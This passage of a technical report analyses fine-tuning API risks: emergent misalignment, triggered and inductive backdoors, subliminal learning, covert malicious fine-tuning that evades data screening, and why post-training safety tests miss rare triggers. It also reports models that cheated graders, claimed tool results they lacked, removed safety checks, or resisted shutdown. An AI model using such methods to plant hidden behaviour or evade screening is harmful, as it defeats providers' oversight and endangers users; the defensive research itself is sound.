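In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of harmful material on one topic and harmless material of the same kind. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but up to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question touched on that topic. Its score on a test of truthfulness did not fall, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

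In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which extended the idea to training files that contain no bad behaviour. They tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and tied those facts to a cue. Without the cue, the model behaved normally. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model gave Hitler's name as its own in 31% of answers with the cue, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The December paper also introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model infers the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from a pattern, so neither has to appear in the training file.

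These experiments show what training can do to a closed model, but not which datasets an ordinary customer could get past OpenAI's safety filters. OpenAI gave Dubiński's team access to fine-tuning without those filters through a programme for researchers. It is unclear whether the filters now reject the published datasets. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes an outside group that tuned GPT-4o on the original insecure-code file through the API, so the filters evidently did not always reject them.

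### Why bad code would make a model hostile

The leading explanation is that a language model can imitate many kinds of character, because it learned from text by and about many kinds of people. Safety training makes a helpful character dominant. Suppose, as a simplification, that there are only two characters, and that the malicious one has weight m. The probability of an answer y to a request x is then

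p(y | x) = (1 − m) × p(y | x, helpful) + m × p(y | x, malicious)

If the helpful character would put a flaw in the code 2% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time, raising m, the malicious character's weight, from 0.1% to 20% increases the probability of flawed code from about 2% to 18%. That cuts the answer's contribution to the training sum from 3.9 to 1.7. Reducing the sum therefore favors a larger m, which affects answers on every subject. If the user asked for flawed code to teach a class, the helpful character would also write it 80% of the time. Raising m would not reduce the sum in that case, which fits the result of the teaching control.

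The numbers are invented, and the formula doesn't explain why the model becomes malicious outside code, since training could reduce the sum just as well by making it malicious only when it writes code. Evans suggests that the change spreads because every example in the file is bad, so none of them trains the model to stay helpful elsewhere. The dilution experiments support this, since adding ordinary conversation narrowed the misbehaviour to code-like prompts.

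OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations a of a middle layer as a sum of a few standard patterns:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

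Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. The network had 2.1 million features. The researchers ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after tuning it on bad data, and picked the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most. They added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether they recovered.

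Ten features had the strongest effect in both directions. The most powerful, called the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, and several of the others were active on sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain.

The rise in this one feature separated every misaligned model the researchers had tuned from every aligned one. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had chosen the feature partly by studying those same misaligned models. A better test used files with only a little bad data. With 5% incorrect answers in the file, the feature was already clearly stronger, though the tuned model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A provider could use this measurement as an early warning, but customers could not because they never see the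 activations.

Reversing the damage took little training. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not return fully to their original level. Dubiński and colleagues later trained an insecure-code GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, and a small effect of the earlier training remained. The model gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of prompts that looked like code, compared with about 0.1% for other prompts.

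The outside group that repeated the original experiment offered a different explanation. Their tuned GPT-4o was chatty, sometimes returned nothing, and wrote answers that a grader often took for human. They proposed that tuning had undone OpenAI's post-training, leaving a plain text predictor that sounds like a random person on the internet. A member of the original team replied that all the tuned models had become less coherent, including the one trained on secure code, and suggested checking whether the insecure-code model resembled a plain text predictor more than the comparison models did. The outside group had conceded that its theory did not neatly fit the secure-code model, which lost coherence without turning malicious.

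OpenAI's experiments are also evidence against the idea that the tuning merely removes safety training. Wang and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. But researchers have had to add to the persona account. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some features weaken during bad training and that reactivating them can repair the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and linked them to stories about villains in web text. Strengthening a single feature caused up to 62% of answers to be misaligned. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagreed in November 2026 about why narrow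 data has such broad effects.

### When the effect fails to appear

Many models hardly show emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, with the problem concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models of more than 200 billion parameters. Researchers at Imperial College London had already shown that smaller models can be affected too. After they tuned small open-weight models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, the models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a weaker effect when the same kinds of advice were mixed with ordinary chat. Of six small models trained on the mixture, only one became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

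How thoroughly a model learns the narrow behaviour also matters. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often tuned models misbehaved inside the domain of the training data and outside it. They converted each rate into a distance z from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The results then fell roughly on a straight line:

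z(outside) = slope × z(inside) + constant

Models from different families, including Llama and Qwen, fell on the same line relating misbehaviour inside the training domain to misbehaviour outside it. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so a customer who wants less broad misbehaviour has to accept weaker narrow misbehaviour too. The reduction in narrow misbehaviour may be small. With a slope of 1 and a constant of −3.2 (values chosen for illustration), a fall from 99% to 96% inside the domain corresponds to a fall from 19% to 7% outside it.

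This may be why gentler training helps so much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment in models tuned through closed APIs while keeping 97.7% of the performance on the task. Stopping early also worked in most cases, because models learned the task before they became misaligned. In the models Evans's team trained, however, flawed code and misaligned answers increased together from early in training. Stopping early is also hard for an API customer, who gets a checkpoint only after each full pass through the data. Betley's team trained its insecure-code GPT-4o for a single pass, so it would have had no earlier checkpoint to use.

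### How a customer could cause it by accident

Customers who misalign a model by accident will most likely do so with a file full of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and every file produced broad misalignment. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Misalignment showed up on the test only once a quarter of the answers in the health file were wrong, or once insecure code made up three quarters of the coding file.

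The researchers had GPT-4o itself write those wrong answers, and mistakes made by people seem much less dangerous. When the OpenAI researchers tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from real projects and on poor answers to mathematics questions, misaligned answers appeared only as the model became incoherent. After they excluded incoherent models, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. A company that tunes a model on its own buggy code is therefore probably at less risk than the original experiment suggests. A company that tunes on thousands of unchecked answers written by a cheap model is closer to the conditions in which the effect appeared.

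Customers who use reinforcement fine-tuning can accidentally misalign a model if their grader is flawed. OpenAI's researchers made the reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned by rewarding it for wrong answers, without ever showing it a bad example. In a more realistic case, a model from the same family learned to cheat on programming tests because its grader didn't detect the cheating. It showed 0% misalignment on the main test, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks from a system.

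Some training files that cause misalignment would look harmless to any reviewer. Tan and colleagues got misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 after tuning it only on eccentric tastes in art, music and books. Tuning it on popular tastes had no such effect. The researchers suspect that the model associates odd preferences with bad intentions.

They also found a partial remedy. A provider or customer can add to every training example an instruction that openly asks for the bad trait. The examples then no longer suggest that the assistant is malicious by nature, and the trait mostly disappears when the instruction is absent. This also worked on the triggered model, even when the instruction didn't name the trigger. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a cue for misaligned answers, and that even innocent instructions, such as one to be truthful, brought out such answers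 in models trained this way.

### Emergent misalignment as a weapon

An attacker usually wants to cause a particular harm at a particular time, and emergent misalignment gives poor control over both. The table compares it with the backdoor that Qi and colleagues made through the same company's API. The tests differ, so only large gaps between the results are meaningful.

| Study | Model | What the researchers counted | Without the cue | With the cue |
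|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues, insecure code | GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to innocent questions | 20% | 65% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, diluted insecure code | GPT-4o | The same | Under 0.4% | Up to 25.0% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, diluted insecure code | GPT-4.1 | The same | Under 2.1% | Up to 43.3% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | The same | Near zero | 7.1% |
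| Qi and colleagues, narrow backdoor | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful answers to harmful requests | 4.2% | 63.3% |

The 65% counts any misaligned answer, so it makes emergent misalignment look more competitive with Qi's backdoor than it is. Qi's backdoor did one specified thing, which was to comply with a harmful request. A misaligned model may praise a dictator, recommend fraud or give bad medical advice, and it often answers well. "They're not coherent," Evans told Quanta Magazine. An attacker can influence the result somewhat by choosing the training data, but this gives far less control than choosing what the model will tell a particular person. Wang and colleagues noticed that models tuned on insecure code talked more about control and invaded privacy more, while those tuned on bad advice gave more harmful advice.

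Without a trigger, the misbehaviour is also easy to see. If a fifth of the answers to simple questions are misaligned, the chance of seeing none in 20 answers is about 1%. Even if only 5.9% are misaligned, a tester who reads 50 answers has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The tester has to ask the right kind of question, though, because a model that still refuses most harmful requests could do well on a test of refusals alone. The application's users would soon notice too, and its owner would probably withdraw it.

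A trigger can hide emergent misalignment, but it doesn't give an attacker control over what the misaligned model does. Anyone able to train a trigger into a model could attach a chosen behaviour to it instead of broad misalignment, and would get a more useful backdoor for the same effort. In the original experiment, the narrow habit of writing insecure code was more useful to an attacker than the broad misalignment that came with it. A coding assistant that quietly adds security flaws to its users' software could do serious damage for months, provided that it did not also raise suspicion with answers such as that AI should rule the world.

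Emergent misalignment suits an attacker who only wants to embarrass a company or ruin its product, such as a disgruntled contractor who prepares its training data. Its main advantage is that the training data can look like poor work. Wang and colleagues warn that incorrect but innocuous-looking data might get past checks for malicious data. If someone traces the problem to the data, the contractor can plausibly blame carelessness for thousands of wrong answers about car repair, but would struggle to explain a secret trigger.

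## Screening the training data

Data screening is the provider's first chance to stop a malicious fine-tuning job. It works well against openly harmful files, but attackers and careless customers can both do damage with examples that break no rules.

### How a provider accepts or refuses a file

The check starts with a classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories. For each example in the file, it produces a score for how likely the example is to break a content rule, or how severely it does so. Let s(x, y) be the score of an example with prompt x and answer y, t the highest score the provider allows, and m the number of violations it tolerates. The provider refuses the job if

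(number of examples with s(x, y) > t) > m

When OpenAI began selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it announced that it screened training data with its Moderation API, a classifier that customers can also call themselves, and with a second moderation system powered by GPT-4. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that one flagged example was then enough for OpenAI to reject a file. In a later rejection message, which a customer posted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, OpenAI instead gave two possible reasons, that the file "contains too many examples" that break its policies or that the file tries to create outputs that break them. OpenAI could use the second reason to refuse a file for its apparent purpose, but the message doesn't explain how OpenAI judges purpose.

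Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the service finds content above a set severity, the job fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories, and Microsoft does not charge for the job. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters for deployed models. *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024) announced the check for GPT-4 in May 2024 and gave two reasons for it: customers feared losing a model's safety training by accident, and Microsoft wanted to stop bad actors from adapting powerful models.

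The number of flagged examples a provider tolerates matters more as files grow. If the classifier wrongly flags one innocent example in a thousand and a single flag is enough for rejection, an honest customer with 100 examples has about a 10% chance of being refused. With 1,000 examples the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 refusal is almost certain. The provider could instead tolerate a fixed share of flagged examples, but a limit of half a percent would allow 500 of them in a 100,000-example file. Souly and colleagues needed at most 90 examples to plant a harmless backdoor in a file of that size. Neither rule works well for large files unless the classifier is very accurate.

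### What the check stops

When Halawi and colleagues submitted an openly harmful file for GPT-4 fine-tuning, OpenAI's filter flagged 99% of the data and OpenAI refused the job. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports the same outcome for such files on GPT-4, but as few as ten harmful examples still made GPT-3.5 more harmful. OpenAI evidently screened data for GPT-4 more strictly, so the cheap attack that Qi and colleagues carried out on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 would probably have failed screening on GPT-4.

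Rejecting a suspicious fine-tuning file is safer than removing its harmful examples, because classifiers miss many of them. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) compared five moderation tools on 1,500 harmful questions, and the best, GPT-4o, filtered out 1,108 (74%). A provider that deleted the flagged questions would still train on the other 392, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undermine a model's safety training. A provider that rejects the whole file only needs to detect that something is wrong with it, which is much easier than catching every harmful example.

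### The cost to honest customers

Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft have complained about refusals they could not understand. *Fine-tuning blocked* describes a file that OpenAI refused for GPT-4.1 mini, although its public moderation tool, at a very strict setting, had flagged nothing in it. OpenAI accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes the same mismatch and asks whether OpenAI adds up risk across the whole file. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) reports a refusal for violence on Microsoft's service, again after the moderation tool had found no problem.

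The public tool therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a file will pass. This may be partly deliberate, since an exact copy of the check would let attackers test their files before uploading them.

Some customers need the material that the filter rejects. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) was building a classifier when Microsoft's check flagged 70 training items for violence. Removing them would have defeated the purpose, and although Ayala's organisation had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models, this did not help during training. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a healthcare customer complains that OpenAI's check flagged names and search results in scientific material. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer reports cutting a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI would accept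 it for GPT-4o mini.

These complaints illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is. Customers whose files pass have no reason to post about it, and outsiders can't check whether the refused files were as innocent as their owners believed. The complaints do show why it is difficult to explain refusals. Microsoft's error messages identify the type of harm and some of the offending lines, which helps honest customers repair their files but also helps dishonest ones, who aren't charged for the failed attempt. OpenAI's message identifies neither the lines nor the category, so honest customers have to guess what to fix.

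### What single examples do not reveal

The rule above computes the score s(x, y) for each example separately, but the model learns from all the examples together. A file can therefore pass even if the combined effect of its examples is harmful.

The insecure code that Betley's team used to misalign GPT-4o fits none of Microsoft's four categories. A programming answer with a security flaw contains no violence or hatred, and programmers make such mistakes every day. The file looks suspicious only when thousands of answers all contain flaws. Even then, the code alone doesn't show whether the file would misalign a model, because the much less harmful teaching file contained the same code.

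Slanted advice presents the same difficulty. A thousand answers that all recommend the same bank would teach the model a bias, but a filter that reads them separately has no rule against any of them, because each may be good advice on its own. Even training on wrong solutions to mathematics problems made a model more inclined towards evil behaviour in earlier work cited by *Knowingly Wrong* (2026).

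Companies can also fail to foresee the effects of their own training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset about business skills, which turned out after release to have made the model more dishonest. Anthropic used the discovery to improve the training of Opus 4.8. Such effects will be even harder to foresee in data that a customer uploads.

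Some simple statistics explain how a model can learn something that no single example reveals. Suppose each example pushes the model towards some behaviour by an amount that averages μ but varies randomly by about σ. Over n examples, the pushes add up to nμ, while the random variation grows only to σ√n. The signal compared with the noise is therefore

nμ / (σ√n) = √n × (μ/σ)

If μ/σ is 0.05, the signal in one example is a twentieth of the noise, and no reviewer could reasonably object to it. Over 6,000 examples, the signal is almost four times the noise. (The 0.05 is an illustration, and real examples do not act on a model quite so independently.)

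Attackers can exploit this gap deliberately. Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a file of examples that each looked harmless could get past OpenAI's checks and produce a GPT-4 that acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that no defence that judges examples one at a time can be sufficient. It supports this with attacks on OpenAI's API in which every example was natural and harmless.

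Halawi's team carried out the attack through OpenAI's programme for outside testers and gave the company more than 90 days' notice before publishing. At that time OpenAI offered GPT-4 fine-tuning only to trusted commercial partners, so the public could not have repeated the attack.

### Reading the whole file

The provider could still check the file as a whole, since the argument against judging examples one at a time doesn't rule that out. The statistics above would then help the provider, because a pattern too weak to see in one example may be obvious in thousands.

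Newer models are better at finding such patterns. In 2024, GPT-4 could not make sense of Halawi's data even with 25 examples to study. Davies and colleagues report that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) found in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4 could too, although an auditor with access only to the training data caught just 23.1% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate. An attack that depends on the screening model failing to understand the data may stop working when the provider upgrades that model.

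The size of training files remains an obstacle to screening. At roughly four characters per token, the largest file that Microsoft accepts holds well over 100 million tokens. A provider would have to sample such a file or have a model summarise it in pieces, and either method could miss a weak pattern. Davies and colleagues also expected the size of training sets to make checks across many examples difficult.

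Spotting an odd pattern is also easier than predicting what an ordinary-looking file will do. Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets that read like normal training data but cause eight unexpected behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. The team developed the datasets on a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model, but many also worked on larger models and on models from other families.

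They then tested whether people and language models could predict these effects from the data. On 64 of the datasets, machine learning researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, so a provider can't assume that its next model will solve the problem.

An accuracy of 86% would be far too low for refusing jobs automatically. If 10 jobs in 10,000 were malicious, a screen that classified 86% of both malicious and innocent jobs correctly would flag about 1,400 innocent jobs to catch eight or nine malicious ones. A provider could still use such predictions to decide which jobs to investigate and what to test in the model after training.

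Other proposals use the model's activations. *Knowingly Wrong* summarises a method from 2025 that first finds a direction v in the activations associated with a trait such as malice. The provider can then run the n uploaded examples through the base model, record the activations a₁ to aₙ, and measure how far they lie along that direction on average:

score = (a₁·v + a₂·v + … + aₙ·v) / n

Here a·v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The provider would treat a file with an unusually high score as suspicious. This check needs no training, and averaging over the file reduces the effect of random variation between examples. But the check covers only traits for which someone has already found a direction.

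*From Data to Behavior* (2026) also predicts unintended behaviour from a dataset before training. Its method extracts features of the data from the model's activations and manipulates them while the model runs. It gave promising results on open-weight Qwen and Gemma models. The researchers couldn't test it on closed models because outsiders cannot see their activations, but the provider could use it on its own models. The method predicts behaviour for the whole dataset and does not identify which examples are responsible, so a customer refused on this basis would get no more explanation than OpenAI's customers get now.

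### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which even a careful reader of the whole training file may find nothing suspicious. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too. Cloud's team found the effect reliably when fine-tuning GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's API.

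The original result came with an important condition, that the teacher and the student share a base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the base model has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. For any given input, let J be the table that records how much each of the base model's outputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. If a student starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

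ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply this movement by d:

d·(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move. The calculation doesn't depend on what the input is about, so it applies to numbers as well as to sentences about cats. If the student is a different model, its outputs depend on its weights in a different way, so the formula no longer contains a square and the student may not move towards the teacher's trait.

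Because of this condition, an attacker who wanted to pass on broad misalignment to GPT-4.1 would first need a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 to write the data, and would presumably have had to get that version past OpenAI's checks. Egler and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning a less likely attack on fine-tuning APIs. But when they included it among eight attacks, their auditor detected it least often.

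An honest customer could meet the condition by accident. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning suggests using a large model's answers to train a smaller one. A customer who instead used an older fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write examples for a new fine-tune of the same model might pass on a fault that nobody had noticed.

Later experiments show that a shared base model is not strictly necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small open models on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for that animal than any of the comparison students, and the typical gain among that 97% was 35 percentage points. When one was Pythia and the other was OLMo, a different kind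 of model, only 14% did, with a typical gain of 2.5 points.

The same researchers also tested how the numbers carry the preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. This kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Where frequencies carry the preference, checking individual lines won't reveal it. A provider could count the numbers across the file, but it would need to know what frequencies were normal and what a deviation meant.

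Studies disagree about how reliable the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it weakened when the addition trained by LoRA was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all its weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untuned model. API customers cannot choose the size of the LoRA addition, so an attacker would have little control over whether the model acquired the trait.

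Researchers have had mixed success in detecting such data before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no trace of the teacher's favourite animal in the base model's activations. Measuring how the data would change the model revealed part of the preference in some cases, but not when the teacher had got its preference from a prompt. The researchers thought they would probably have missed the signal if they hadn't known what to look for. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a more promising method, which searches for a written prompt that captures the data's hidden effect. A provider could read that prompt before training a student.

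Stronger versions of the attack may not need a shared base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports a hidden bias that carried over between model families, including into GPT-4.1. In its tests, none of 11 defences applied to the data reliably removed the bias, even when the defender knew how the attack worked.

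## Testing the tuned model before it is served

A training file that passes data screening can still produce a harmful model, so providers also test the model after tuning. This test works even if the provider doesn't understand the customer's data, because a model that has lost its refusals will answer harmful requests however innocent its training examples looked. But the test covers only some kinds of harm, and a model that misbehaves only when given a secret cue will usually pass.

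### What OpenAI and Microsoft test

OpenAI sorts harm into 13 categories. Nine have concrete definitions: hate, hate with threats, threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, statements of intent to self-harm, encouragement or instructions for self-harm, and advice on illicit acts such as shoplifting. OpenAI defines the other four (advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data) only as content of that kind that violates its policies.

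Each category has its own pass threshold. If the test uses n prompts in a category and f of the answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model when

f / n > t

in any category, where t is that category's threshold. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of prompts. A customer whose model fails learns which categories were responsible, and OpenAI suggests adding training data in those areas.

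The thresholds have to be fairly lenient because a model must pass all 13. If a harmless model had a 1% chance of failing each category, independently of the others, OpenAI would block 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%, of harmless jobs. The test has also produced at least one apparent false alarm. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer who was teaching GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis reports that a model failed the test even though an earlier one, trained on the same file with the same settings, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

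Microsoft tests tuned models only for the four categories of harm it screens training data for: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. After training, an automated system simulates a conversation with the tuned model. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, Microsoft withholds the model, names the categories the model failed and doesn't charge for the training. Microsoft uses the same approach for tuned models as for base models, and customers cannot change the thresholds.

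Microsoft also sells customers safety evaluations for testing their own applications. In these, one GPT-4o model, tuned for the purpose, simulates an attacker while another labels the answers by risk, from very low to high. Microsoft's test of tuned models draws on the same family of safety measures and probably works in a similar way.

Microsoft logs only whether the tuned model was deployable. This protects the customer's privacy, but if someone later discovers a backdoor, that record won't show how narrowly the model passed.

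### Harms outside the categories

The table lists some harms that a backdoor could cause and the test categories nearest to them. Some matches are uncertain because OpenAI's definitions are partly vague.

| Harm | OpenAI's categories | Microsoft's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | Illicit acts | Only if the answer is violent, sexual, hateful or about self-harm |
| Abuse of the user | Hate, threatening harassment | Hate and fairness, violence |
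| Dangerous medical or financial advice | Possibly advice | Self-harm, in a few cases |
| Leaked personal or secret data | Sensitive data, highly sensitive data | None |
| Insecure code | None | None |
| Biased product recommendations | None | None |
| Harmful commands on a user's computer | None | None |

Leaving out the last three harms is a serious gap because they suit an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. A coding model could do well in all 13 categories even if it added a security flaw to every program it wrote. Microsoft's own security researchers consider sabotage of this general kind a practical risk. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

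Like slanted training data, biased recommendations show up only across many answers. If the base model recommends a certain bank 20% of the time and the tuned model does so 30% of the time, about 200 questions about banks would usually reveal the difference. But the provider would first have to think of asking about banks. It would also have to decide whether the preference was a fault, since a bank could legitimately tune a model to recommend its own accounts.

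OpenAI's categories cover sensitive data, but its test may miss a model that leaks such data. A model in a customer service application might have access to account records and be able to send messages. If the provider tests the model without those records and tools, the test won't expose the leak, because the model has no account data to reveal and no way to send it.

OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure a model suits their use. An honest customer can do this better than OpenAI, because the customer knows what the application is for. But these evaluations offer no protection if the customer is the attacker.

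### Why a fixed test misses a trigger

Adding categories would not solve the problem of backdoors, because the test prompts would still have to contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a fraction p of prompts, each test prompt has a probability 1 − p of missing it. The probability that n independent prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million triggers the backdoor, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of triggering it at least once. A 95% chance would take about three million prompts. An attacker can also choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text, which makes the odds per prompt far lower than one in a million.

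Repeating the test with the same prompts doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger. Running 100 rounds with 10,000 new prompts each would raise the chance of including a trigger that appears in one in a million prompts to 63%.

Even a prompt that happens to contain the trigger is unlikely to get the model blocked, since one bad answer doesn't push a category over its threshold. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate b without the trigger and a with it, its average failure rate on the test is

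b + p(a − b)

The GPT-3.5 Turbo model that Qi and colleagues backdoored in 2023 gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test prompts without the trigger and 63.3% with it. If one prompt in a hundred had contained the trigger, the overall rate would have been only 4.8%. If the test had a hypothetical threshold of 10%, about a tenth of the prompts would have had to contain the trigger for the model to fail.

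The same threshold would easily catch a model that had lost its refusals. In a test of 100 harmful requests, the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Qi and colleagues trained on ten harmful examples would fail about 89 times, and the version trained on Alpaca about 32 times. The backdoored model would fail about four times. The first two models had no hidden cue, so almost any set of harmful requests would have exposed the problem.

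A lower threshold wouldn't separate attackers from honest customers either. Blocking the backdoored model would require a threshold below 4.2%, which would also block the model innocently trained on Alpaca.

Later research supports the idea that a good backdoor does not change a model's ordinary behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested models whose training the researchers fully controlled, which gave them far more power than an API customer has. The backdoored models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary inputs, at every model size and after every stage of training, and they rarely, if ever, misbehaved without the trigger.

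A test can also miss a problem because of the system prompt it uses. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, tuned a small open-weight model on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. When given the instruction that accompanied the poisoned examples, the tuned model produced misaligned answers 16% of the time, compared with about 7% before tuning. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, tuning made no difference, so a provider that tested only with its own standard prompt would have missed the problem. Training on the poisoned examples alone had little effect. The backdoor appeared when the researchers added the clean examples, so a provider can't infer a combined file's safety from tests of models trained on its parts.

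A provider is more likely to find a backdoor if it tests the model with the customer's own system prompt and looks for clues to the trigger in the training data, as a fine-tuning audit does, than if it only guesses at the trigger.

### Behaviour that grows in later training

A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Some planted behaviour is too rare to notice after one round of training but becomes common after the next.

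Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, demonstrated this in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. Both worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. Supervised tuning on poisoned data taught them to consult an outside source that the attacker controlled, but at that stage they did so only 0 to 0.2% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they did so 40% to 98% of the time on inputs like those used in training and 13% to 30% on held-out tasks. The attacker didn't have to alter the data, reward or procedure of the reinforcement learning.

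The habit grew because it paid. The outside source could supply correct answers, so the model earned a higher reward by consulting it than by working alone. As a simplification, suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of the habit by a constant r. After k rounds,

odds after = odds before × rᵏ

A habit that appears 0.2% of the time has odds of 1 to 499. If each round multiplies those odds by 1.1 (an invented value for r), the habit appears 19% of the time after 50 rounds and 98% after 106. A habit with a true rate of zero would not grow, but a tester who sees no instance in 1,000 answers can't conclude that the rate is zero, because it could easily be 0.1% or 0.2%.

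The outside source's replies during training also biased the models' opinions, for example in favor of a brand, and these biases remained after the models stopped consulting it. Neither OpenAI's 13 categories nor Microsoft's four include such a bias.

Current detection tools did poorly. Guard models, classifiers that look for harmful text, didn't flag the mechanism. Auditors built from language models reached a precision of only 4.5%, even after Zhang repeatedly refined their prompts, which means more than 95 of every 100 alarms were false. Precision depends partly on how rare malicious cases are, and it doesn't measure what share of them the auditors caught.

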